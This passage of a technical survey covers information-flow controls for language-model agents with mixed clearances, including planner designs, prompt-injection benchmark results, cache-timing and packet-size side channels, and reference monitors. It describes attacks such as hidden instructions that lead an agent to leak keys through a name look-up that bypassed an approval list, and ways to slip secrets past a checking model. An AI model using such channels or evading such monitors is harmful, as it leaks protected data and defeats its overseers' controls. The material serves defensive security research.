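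The yes-or-no answer carries D2's label even though it is a single bit. Costa and colleagues also record the form of each value in its label, so that a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. This makes sense for integrity, because an attacker can hardly fit a hidden instruction into one bit. It makes less sense for confidentiality, because one bit may be the whole secret, such as whether a reactor exists. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) holds that checking the form of an answer declassifies nothing. Somebody with authority over D2 has to decide whether Cara may have the answer.

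FIDES does not stop every leak of this kind. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly into anything an outsider can observe. But an agent's choice of action can also depend on a secret. Suppose the planner inspects D2 and, depending on what it finds, sends Cara one of two Unclassified files, both already in variables. The permitted-flow policy allows either file to be sent because of its label, but the choice tells Cara something about D2. A stricter property, noninterference, would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

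### Attacks and completed tasks in AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 goals for an attacker. They paired every task with every attack goal in the same setting. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and placed instructions in the data that the agent would read. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, which reads every result, and ran both with and without the policy check. The last column leaves out cases in which, on inspection, the benchmark had wrongly counted an attack as successful:

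| Planner, using GPT-4o | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no check | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with check | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no check | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with check | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The basic planner with a policy check also stopped every attack, so the security comes from the check. Hiding data in variables recovers some of the usefulness lost to the check. The basic planner completed 84 per cent of tasks without the check. With the check on, it completed 42 per cent, averaged over the four settings, and FIDES completed about 50 per cent. The gap between them grew to 16 percentage points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled variables better.

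Some of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy forbids if the file is untrusted.

The finding of zero successful attacks depends on the labels and policies. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an organisation does not know in advance where an attacker will write. Their policies also allowed some actions that AgentDojo counts as attacks, such as sending certain messages without web links. After inspection, they did not count attacks as successful if they only altered a text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything.

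The results are also limited for an organisation with several clearances, because the test hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. They are good evidence that labels can stop hidden instructions, but they do not measure how much useful work Ben's agent could do while keeping D2 from Cara.

### Why labels keep rising

A planner's context tends to accumulate restrictions as it reads data. After Ben's agent reads D2, it can no longer write to Cara, and after it reads an untrusted web page, it can no longer make payments either. It will never regain either ability in that context. This is the label creep of the high-water mark, applied to integrity labels as well as confidentiality labels.

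More precise labels would help if someone could tell which inputs a reply depends on. An analyst can trace each output of an ordinary program to its inputs, but a language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can reliably show that a particular sentence does not depend on D2. Costa and colleagues therefore give every model output the join of the labels on all its inputs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use the same rule and describe it as a deliberate overestimate. Training the model to ignore D2 would not justify a lower label because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, trained behaviour holds only with some probability.

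Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2024. Their method looks for a smaller set of inputs that leads to a similar reply, then generates the reply again from those inputs alone. If D2 is not among them, the new reply cannot quote it. This makes the label easier to defend than one based on a guess about what influenced the original reply. But if D2 affected which inputs the method kept, the selection could still reveal something about D2.

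Starting a new context also returns the label to its lowest level, but the agent loses what it has learned. Designs published in 2026 are meant to avoid that loss.

### Plans that a program can check in advance

SPA, the design by Girrens and Wang, is meant for agents that remember results from one request to the next. Such an agent might store the fraudulent invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. SPA's planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs and cannot revise it afterwards.

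The planner writes in a small language with six kinds of step. A step can fetch a stored result, call a tool, question a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat an action. The language allows no arithmetic or hidden computation, so a program can trace every flow of data before execution. For a step that uses values x₁ to xₙ, the program calculates

label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

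where pc is the label of the request and of any decisions that led to this step. Suppose a plan sends Cara one public file if D2 mentions sodium and another if it does not. The files are Unclassified, but pc carries D2's label in both branches, so SPA rejects the plan before it runs. This closes the gap that FIDES leaves open.

SPA stores each result separately from its label and from a short description of what it is. A later planner receives only the description. When a plan fetches the result, the original label comes back with it, so a payment made a day later is subject to the same check as one made immediately. Girrens and Wang designed this memory for one user. If two users shared it, the descriptions would need labels too, because a description that one user's planner wrote from a secret request could reveal that request to the other user.

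The tests used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano. Girrens and Wang ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacks, then split the tasks into sequences of requests to test the memory:

| Test | Labels | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
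| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of the attacks in this test, so the labels could prevent only a few more. They stopped four attacks on single requests that had succeeded without them, but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. Most of the tasks that could no longer be completed used outside data, such as an invoice, in an action that required trusted data.

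When an earlier step had stored a result in memory that a later request needed, the planner found it 89.9 per cent of the time with labels on. However, Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their experiments hardly tested delayed attacks through memory. Only 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded even when planners could read the stored contents with labels off.

In another test, the system planned with abstract tools, as in ACE, and about three-quarters of the runs failed because it could not match those tools to installed ones. With labels off, the agent completed only 14.1 per cent of single-request tasks.

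### Recovering from a blocked action

APPA, which Kravchenko and colleagues designed, focuses on what an agent can do after a check blocks it. Each of its labels also consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. Before each call, APPA works out the label that the call would produce. Checking only the agent's current label would allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in one operation, because the agent would not yet have read the ledger. APPA checks again when the result arrives, in case the tool returned something more sensitive than expected.

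Reading more documents can never clear a blocked release, because each document can only add restrictions. APPA therefore searches for an approved way forward:

- If the call needs an earlier step, such as a legal review, the agent can complete that step.
- An authority can approve the exact call once. The approval does not carry over to other calls.
- An approved program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
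- The agent can do the sensitive reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of its context.

The child starts with the parent's label, so it cannot be used to escape restrictions that already apply. A support agent might send a child to read a public page of bug reports and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. The parent never reads the page, so hidden instructions on it do not reach the parent's context. A hostile page could still cause the child to return a false severity, and the organisation has to decide whether to trust that value. If the child reads D2 instead, its answer needs D2's label unless someone with the authority to declassify it does so.

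APPA also borrows from gradual typing, a method that lets programmers add type information to a program bit by bit. A tool without a label produces data marked "unknown", which the agent can use until a sensitive action requires a label. An approved procedure must then supply one within a fixed limit, or the action fails. This would let a company start using APPA before it has labelled every tool, although the guarantee depends on each procedure assigning a strict enough label.

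Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 tasks from an existing security benchmark and 20 company workflows of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 64 to 77 per cent of the benchmark tasks and 87 to 91 per cent of the workflows, depending on the model and instructions. Most of its usefulness came from its recovery features. With one of the models, removing the suggested ways forward lowered the workflow completion rate from 88 per cent to 35 per cent, and removing child branches lowered it to 56.5 per cent.

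The 1,320 successes come from repeated runs of only 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than successes on 1,320 different tasks would be. APPA also did much better than two versions of FIDES, which allowed attacks in 26 to 35 per cent of the workflow runs. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured those versions themselves, with policies that did not cover several of the workflows' rules, such as those on the exact recipient. The comparison shows how much the results depend on the policies, but it is little evidence of which design is better.

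### Fewer requests for human approval

When a check blocks an action, many agents prompt the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, to reduce the number of these requests. Its planner receives the label of its context and the policy of every tool, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. The planner must also justify opening a hidden variable before doing so.

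Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose an untrusted email contains ten tasks, each requiring a trusted tool call. Without the endorsement, opening the email would make the context untrusted and lead to ten requests for approval. If the user reads the email and endorses it, the agent can do all ten tasks after one request.

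On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without any approvals. On WASP, a test of web agents, it needed no approvals. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only on tasks that the agent completed, and assumed that the user would always approve, so they measured how often the agent would interrupt the user but not whether the user would notice an attack.

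Prudentia has no equivalent request for declassifying data, because whether someone may receive private information depends on the situation. Instead, Prudentia requests approval for each release separately. This is sensible for personal email, but a request to release D2 has to go to someone authorized to declassify Nuclear material, not to Ben.

### Letting a model decide what to release

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, propose using a separate model call to decide whether an agent may release protected information to an unknown recipient. Their system, FlowSeal, protects a person's private records from people who write to that person's agent. A program outside the model intercepts the agent's every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks those to banned ones. If the agent has read protected records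 and the recipient is unknown, the program sends the records and the proposed message to a checking model, which replies "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

They compared FlowSeal with agents that relied on instructions in the prompt, including a detailed procedure for obtaining consent. The attackers disguised their requests as ordinary work. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times:

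| Form of the request | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Correcting a list of true and false records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Instructions split between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

This is a large improvement, and FlowSeal still completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 per cent for the consent procedure. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage for the second kind of request was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7 per cent with another model-based defence. Shim and colleagues did not compare FlowSeal with FIDES. They say that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues describe a policy check in ordinary code.

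FlowSeal comes with a proof that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly outputs "SAFE". That model can release text written by an agent that has read secret records, so it needs the exemption given to a trusted subject. It meets some of the requirements for that exemption: the program calls it whether or not the agent identifies a request as sensitive, its prompt excludes the attacker's conversation, and it has one narrow task.

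It does not meet the main requirement, which is evidence that it will not misuse the exemption. The task is narrow, but an evaluator cannot read and verify the model that performs it the way they could with code. The evidence consists of tests, and the model failed some of them. In the second kind of request, 2.4 per cent of runs leaked something. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 would have about an even chance of success, since 1 − 0.976³⁰ is about 0.52.

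The checking model is also less isolated than it appears, because an attacker can influence the agent's message, which goes straight into the checking model's prompt. Shim and colleagues exclude attacks through hidden instructions from their study. They report that the checking model mainly misses paraphrases, and acknowledge that someone might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. The theorem of Glukhov and colleagues points to another weakness, which is that the attacker and the agent may have agreed on a code earlier in the conversation, and the checking model does not see that conversation.

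Replacing the checking model with a fixed rule works poorly in this design. When Shim and colleagues blocked every message that would have gone to the model, leakage from shared pages was 1.3 per cent, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. All the recipients were unknown, and nobody answered the requests for permission. When they allowed every such message, 24.9 per cent of the items leaked. Even the complete system delivered only 32.7 per cent of the authorised disclosures in a test where the owner of the records was willing to consent. The other defences delivered 61 to 86 per cent, partly because they asked for consent more often.

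For personal correspondence, an owner might reasonably accept a small leak rate so that the agent can answer strangers. For D2, the checking model should be able to block a message but never release one. Ben's agent can write its ordinary messages to Cara in a separate context that has never held D2, where no exemption is needed. It can send anything drawn from D2 to a person authorized to declassify it.

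## Leaks through shared hardware, caches and timing

When an agent writes to Cara from a context that has never held D2, it passes every access check. But the server may run that context on the same processor and from the same queue as Ben's other work. If Ben's work delays the reply to Cara, she can use the delay to infer something about what he is doing. The Bell–LaPadula rules cover only access to objects, so they do not prevent this.

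*Security Engineering* describes a simple case on an old time-sharing computer. A High program moves the disk's reading head to the outer edge to signal a 1 and to the inside to signal a 0. A Low program can work out the bit from how long its own next read takes. This is a covert channel because the High program sends the signal on purpose, whereas in a side channel ordinary work produces the signal unintentionally. The same delay can serve as either, but a defence that stops accidental signals may not stop deliberate ones.

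### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can give private data to somebody else's program and be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong result, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

Lampson's examples of leaks start with a program that stores the data until its owner calls it. Others use files, messages, file locks, or the bill, which the owner is entitled to see and which can contain a coded message. In the final example, the program varies its load on the machine, and another program detects the slowdowns. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels.

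Lampson proposed that a confined program should keep no data between calls, and that any program it calls should be either trusted or confined too. To close the remaining channels, the customer would set the program's bill and its load on the machine in advance. The operating system would enforce both, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Lampson admitted that this could be inefficient. A more efficient alternative was to accept a leak and limit how much information it could carry.

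### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a definition of security that covers such channels. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one security domain is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For a machine that always responds to the same commands in the same way, the condition is

out(Cara, w) = out(Cara, purge(w)),

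where w is any sequence of commands from all users, and out(Cara, w) is everything Cara then sees. The function purge deletes the commands of users working at levels that Cara's level does not dominate. If Ben opens D2, Cara asks a question and Ben requests a summary, Cara must see exactly what she would have seen if she had been alone on the machine.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so Cara may get two different replies to one question even if Ben does nothing. The condition must therefore compare probabilities. However Cara behaves, and for any two things b and b′ that Ben might do,

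P[Cara's view ∈ S | b] = P[Cara's view ∈ S | b′] for every set S of possible views.

Her view includes the text of each reply, the moment each word arrives, any error messages and the bill.

The largest difference between the two sides, over all sets S, measures the leak. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, call it the attacker's advantage. Suppose Cara's reply begins within a tenth of a second 90 per cent of the time when Ben has just used a certain document, and 20 per cent of the time when he has not. Her advantage is 0.7. If she thought beforehand that he was equally likely to have used it or not, she can now guess correctly 85 per cent of the time. The advantage ranges from 0, when she learns nothing, to 1, when she can always tell whether he used it.

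Noninterference restricts what Ben's actions reveal. It would not stop Cara from reading D2 if D2 was in the system before anyone logged in, so an organisation also needs the access rules.

### Refusals that confirm a secret

Suppose Cara asks the assistant for the report on the reactor's coolant, and it replies that she isn't cleared for it. She now knows that the report exists. The assistant followed the access rule but still violated noninterference, because she would have received a different reply if nobody had written the report.

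Designers of multi-level databases met this problem early. In an example from *Security Engineering*, a High user has created a file called "agents", and a Low user tries to create one with the same name. If the system blocks the request, it reveals that the High file exists. If it allows the request, it must keep two files with the same name, which database designers call polyinstantiation.

The problem gets harder when Low users act on what they see. If a High user assigns a secret cargo to a ship, a Low user may think the ship is empty and send it elsewhere. In American systems, the High user entered a false but harmless cargo as a cover story for Low users to see. British systems replied "Classified" instead. This was easier to build and avoided mistakes with the false cargo, such as a Low user trying to add to it. However, it showed Low users that something was hidden, and everyone tended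 to need the highest clearance to get their work done.

An assistant can often avoid both by answering only from documents the user may read. "The documents open to you do not mention this" is true whether or not D2 exists, and an assistant that searches separate indexes gives this answer without extra work. This is harder for a model trained on D2 and taught to refuse. If it refuses to discuss one site but says it knows nothing about another, Cara can tell which site matters. Refusing every question about reactors would treat all sites alike, but the list of forbidden subjects must not come from the secret documents.

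Cover stories are a poor fit for a language model because the model would have to keep the false account consistent through any number of questions, and colleagues might base real decisions on it.

### Cached prompts

Before a model writes its first word, it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in the prompt. Two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same numbers for that part, so a server can store them and skip the work next time. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that serving programs divide the prompt into blocks and look up each one by an identifier:

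identifier of block j = H(identifier of block j − 1, tokens in block j),

where H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. Nothing in the formula depends on who sent the prompt. If Ben's request has left the opening of D2 in the cache, a request from Cara that begins with the same text will get a faster reply.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They compared response times for new prompts and for prompts whose opening had been sent before. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters so that no real user's text could interfere. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Perplexity, shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into vectors.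 Caches for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models were shared only within each customer organisation.

After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its vector model before the results became public. Limiting a cache to one organisation separates competitors, but not Ann and Ben, who work for the same employer. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company could register separate organisations for groups of employees who must not learn each other's secrets.

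They could not recover an unknown prompt word by word. A timing test can confirm a guess about a long piece of text, but it can't reliably detect one extra word, and each test puts the guess into the cache. The risk is greatest when Cara already knows roughly what the text says, for example because it comes from a standard form or she has an old copy of the report.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster processors and almost disappears on a busy server, where requests wait in the queue for longer than the time the cache saves. A busy server is still not safe, because the queue also leaks information.

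Details other than response time can also reveal a cache match. DeepSeek's service reports how many tokens of each prompt came from its cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed that each DeepSeek user had a separate cache, but if users shared one, this figure would reveal a match directly, much like Lampson's bill. The vectors from OpenAI's model also changed slightly when the response time suggested that the prompt was cached. To hide a match completely, a provider would have to remove such differences as well as the time saved.

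### Queues and batches

A server handles requests in steps and can process only a limited number of tokens in each. Suppose the limit is 2,048, and a request of 2,048 tokens is ahead of Cara's one-line question. The long request fills the whole step, so Cara's question waits for the next one. If half the long request is already in the cache, her question fits into the same step and she gets her answer sooner.

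Sun and Xiao found that when vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, skipped 1,024 tokens of one request, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a match without measuring the response time of the request that caused it.

The researchers also replayed real traffic on a server running at up to half its capacity. A single test detected whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. The method worked less well when requests were spread over several servers without regard to what each had cached. With a large model at half capacity, the advantage fell to about 0.45. The researchers ran all the tests on their own machines, so the results do not show that any particular commercial service leaks this way today.

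In one test of a system that searches documents to answer questions, a user asked about a collection of 48 encyclopedia articles, and an attacker tried to work out which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker chose correctly in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on how busy the server was, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The attacker knew when the user would ask, which made the task easier.

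All of these articles were public, so labeling each document would not have prevented the leak. D3 is Unclassified, but the fact that Ben consulted it while working on a Secret project may be secret.

*CachePrune* (2026) proposes to share only the cached text that a program judges harmless. This may protect names and account numbers inside prompts, but it can't protect the choice of a public document. CacheSolidarity instead lets users share cached text until the pattern of sharing looks suspicious, then isolates that text. Sun and Xiao tested this and several other defences:

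| Defence | Advantage left to the attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the request that reuses cached text | 0.96 to 0.99 | users lose the faster reply |
| Random delays, typically about 20 ms | about 0.99 for 1,024 tokens or more | slightly slower replies |
| Random delays long enough to reduce the advantage to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply on average |
| CacheSolidarity | about 0.98 | a few checks on each reuse |

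They also prove that any benefit users can notice leaks information about other users. If Cara's view has the same distribution whether or not Ben sent a text, her average waiting time is the same too, so she gains nothing from his cached work and only the provider can benefit from the sharing. If a leak of ε is acceptable and k other accounts sent the text, her average gain is at most R × k × ε, where R is the range of possible waiting times. With waits of up to ten seconds, five other accounts and ε = 0.01, she could gain at most half a second on average.

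Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another. vLLM supports this with a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's identifier. If Ann's and Ben's requests carry different salts, neither request can match the other's cached text.

Separating users' caches slows responses more when their prompts have more text in common. Gu and colleagues expect the slowdown to be small, because different users seldom send prompts with the same long opening. Pennas and colleagues report that CacheSolidarity reuses up to 70 per cent more cached text than a system that isolates every user, and responds up to 30 per cent faster. An organisation whose staff all search the same documents will probably see a difference closer to the one Pennas and colleagues report. It can reduce the slowdown by giving one salt to each label instead of one to each user,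 since people working at the same label may share cached text.

A salt hides the text of Ben's prompts but not his activity. A Trojan horse in his session can signal the secret by making the server busy or leaving it idle, and Cara can measure the difference even if the caches are separate. Sun and Xiao conclude that separate caches leak nothing, but they assume that Ben would send prompts of the same length at the same times whatever the secret was.

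### What a small leak can carry

Suppose such a program sends one bit with each of Cara's requests by loading the server or leaving it alone, and she reads the bit wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If both kinds of error are equally likely, the most information that one request can carry is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the error rate. For p = 0.1, this gives 0.53 bits. At ten requests a second, the channel carries 5.3 bits a second, so a 256-bit encryption key takes about 48 seconds. The sender needs a good error-correcting code to approach this rate, but Lampson had already noted that such codes can get a message through however faint the signal is.

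The US Department of Defense published its standard for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, in 1985. *Security Engineering* gives the department's target for covert channels as about one bit per second, which was also the best that developers could regularly achieve on time-sharing systems. The example channel is five times faster:

| Secret | At 1 bit per second | At 5.3 bits per second |
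|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 6 hours 40 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 10-megabyte photograph | 2.5 years | 174 days |

The target makes sense for satellite photographs but not for encryption keys, which is one reason armed forces keep encryption in separate hardware. An AI system should likewise keep keys and passwords out of any context that shares a machine with users who have lower clearances.

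Adding noise slows a channel, but it takes a lot of noise to slow it much. In the example, cutting the rate to one bit per second would require enough noise to raise Cara's error rate from 10 to about 32 per cent. Even at an error rate of 45 per cent, which corresponds to an advantage of only 0.1, the key would leak in about an hour. Limiting requests reduces the rate in direct proportion, so allowing ten requests a minute instead of ten a second would increase that time to about two and a half days.

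Operating systems have also used fixed shares of time. If the server reserves half its time for Secret work and leaves that half idle when there is none, Ben's load does not affect Cara's waiting time. Someone may still need to adjust the shares, and each change can leak a few bits, so changes should be rare.

### The size and timing of encrypted packets

People who never use the assistant may still be able to watch its network traffic. Most services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. The encryption used on the web hides the words in each piece but keeps its length, apart from a constant:

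size of encrypted data = size of original data + C.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of these packets reveal the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each many times, along with 11,716 questions on other subjects. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the traffic alone. The classifiers scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure that combines how many of these conversations a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The lowest score for any model was 71 per cent.

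The paper also estimates that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target subject, the classifier would find at least 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations for 17 models, without a false alarm. The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 other questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce two or three false alarms, against a 5 to 20 per cent chance of finding the one conversation about the target subject. The risk is clearer when an observer already has a short list of people or subjects to watch.

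McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the models that was hardest to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | larger packets |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | text arrives less smoothly |
| Insert false packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

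For most other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some providers declined to act, and others did not reply. The two researchers think padding probably makes the known attack impractical, but their classifiers improved with more training data.

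*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that combine packet sizes, timing, bursts and the overall progress of a reply, so a defence has to reshape all of these together. Rewording the prompts reduced the attacks' accuracy at identifying which model a person was using from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent, so the traffic still leaked a good deal of information.

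The thorough solution is to send packets of one size at a constant rate, even when there is no text to send. Designers of mixed-clearance networks used such padding long before language models. For an assistant, it wastes bandwidth and slows replies. An organisation that can do without word-by-word delivery could instead wait until each reply is complete and pad it to one of four standard lengths. The length would then reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per reply, though the time of delivery could reveal more unless the server also sent replies at fixed times.

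### Remnants in GPU memory

Most language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have small, fast local memory for intermediate results. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024) showed that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs. One program could therefore read what another had left behind, even if the two ran in separate containers.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a model with 7 billion weights, the leak came to about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the model's reply to another user. This is far more data than the timing channel in the example leaks, and reading it requires no clever coding.

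The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU, so the flaw matters most on machines where several groups run their own software, and much less on a service where Cara can only send prompts. It is also easier to fix than a timing channel, because the system only has to overwrite the memory before the next program starts. The designers overlooked local memory, which in Bell–LaPadula terms is an object that needs a label.

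### Dedicated hardware and confidential computing

An organisation can remove most of these channels by giving each label its own machines. Ben's work then cannot fill Cara's queue, use her cache or leave data behind on her GPU. However, separate machines sit idle more often. If three groups each need up to four GPUs, but never more than six between them at once, a shared system needs six GPUs and three separate systems need twelve. Machines that share a network can still reveal packet sizes and delays, so the strictest organisations separate the networks too.

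A cheaper arrangement is to run work for one label at a time on the same machine, clearing all its memory before switching to the next label. The switches have to follow a fixed timetable, because if the machine switched to Secret work whenever Ben had some, Cara could tell from the interruptions when he was busy.

Confidential computing protects against a different observer, the operator of the machine. The processor encrypts a running program's memory with a key that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. It also signs a statement of which software it has loaded, which a customer can check before sending any data. This is useful when an organisation rents machines from a company whose staff have no clearance, because an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

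The encryption does much less to keep users apart. If Ann and Ben send requests to the same protected program, they share its cache and queue as they would without encryption. Cara can still measure how long her replies take, and an observer on the network still sees the size of every packet. An organisation with several labels would therefore run a separate protected program for each label, and would still need fixed shares of the processor to hide how busy each program is.

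## Securing the networks, hosts and model weights

A separate protected program for each label helps only if something sends Ann's request to the right one. That job falls to ordinary software outside the model, and the other controls depend on such software too:

| Control | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Adapter matched to credentials | nobody has tampered with the credentials on their way from the login system |
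| Permission check at retrieval | the access lists are current, and nobody can open the index files directly |
| Learned refusal | the system prompt states the user's true role, and nobody has retrained the model |
| Label check on an agent's tool calls | the agent has no other way to reach the tool |
| Separate caches | the server puts the right salt on each request |
| Capability tier | the account's owner is the one using it, and the weights are still on the developer's servers |

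Suppose Cara takes over the program that manages the clearance directory and gives herself Ben's clearance. The retrieval filter will then return D2 to her even though it is working as designed, so no improvement to the filter or the model would prevent this.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson, described the component an operating system needs for this job, the reference monitor. A program can reach a file or device only through the monitor, which compares each request with the policy and permits or refuses it. The monitor has to check every request and resist tampering, and it has to be small enough for people to analyse completely, because otherwise nobody could be confident that it meets the first two requirements.

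Even a perfect monitor fails if the operating system beneath it lets another program overwrite its memory. The trusted computing base therefore includes the monitor and everything else whose failure would break the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, includes the host's operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs, and the policy itself. If the system tracks labels, the labels and the code that updates them belong there too. For an AI service whose users hold different clearances, the list is long:

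- the login system and the directory of clearances
- the program that sets a session's level and selects its weights, adapters and indexes
- the labels, the access lists and the code that calculates joins
- the gateway that checks tool calls and the proxy that checks outgoing traffic
- the operating systems, the software that separates virtual machines, and the processors' drivers and firmware
- the encryption keys
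- the systems that build and install software and weights
- the administrators who can change any of these

The build systems are easy to overlook. A white paper by Anthropic and the security company Irregular on confidential computing for AI services treats the procedure for installing a model and the environment for building the protected program as separate components. If an intruder alters the program while engineers are building it, the altered program becomes the official version, so the processor's signed statement will still match.

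The language model, the embedding model and most tools are not on the list. An organisation that relies on the model's learned refusals has to add the model, its training data and everybody who could have edited that data. The list should be as short as possible, and this adds billions of weights that nobody can check.

### The case for treating the model as untrusted

The star property is based on the assumption that any program may be hostile, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model in an agent the same way. The security argument should hold whichever model an organisation installs, and whether a forbidden action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own objectives.

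Attackers repeatedly evaded the learned defences that researchers tried on image classifiers, and they have kept evading such defences in language models without much extra effort. In all 11 real attacks on AI products that researchers examined, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more rights than its task needed.

In one attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the attacker hid an instruction in a code file to read secret keys and then run a command that checks whether another machine responds. The command first looks up the machine's name, which contained the keys, so the look-up sent them to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its designers had exempted this one. A list of dangerous commands protects only if it is complete. A rule at the edge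 of the network that covers every outgoing message, including look-ups, works without anyone having to foresee which command an attacker will choose.

The researchers admit they do not know how to produce the policy for a general agent. The right permissions change with the task, as they do for the browser agent that Christodorescu and colleagues describe. Nobody can yet translate a request in ordinary language into formal rules and guarantee that the translation is correct. Having a second model write or apply the rules would make the trusted computing base probabilistic.

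This difficulty is much smaller for clearances because dominance is already a formal rule, and a program can compare two labels without interpreting what Ann wants. If D2's label is correct, the argument therefore applies more strongly to keeping D2 from Ann than to the general-purpose agents the researchers had in mind.

### What a monitor leaves to the model

The monitor does not block access that a user is authorized to have. Ben is allowed to read D2 and send a summary to colleagues in the Nuclear compartment. If hidden text in another report causes the assistant to put the wrong operating temperature in the summary, the summary still passes every label check, and Ben's colleagues receive a dangerous mistake. A robust model might have ignored the hidden text. Integrity labels would help only if someone had marked the report containing it as untrusted.

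Fixed rules are even less useful for protecting a model's capabilities from distillation because, as with mosaic prompts, no single request has to look suspicious. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a statement by the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that Chinese companies use distillation against leading American models.

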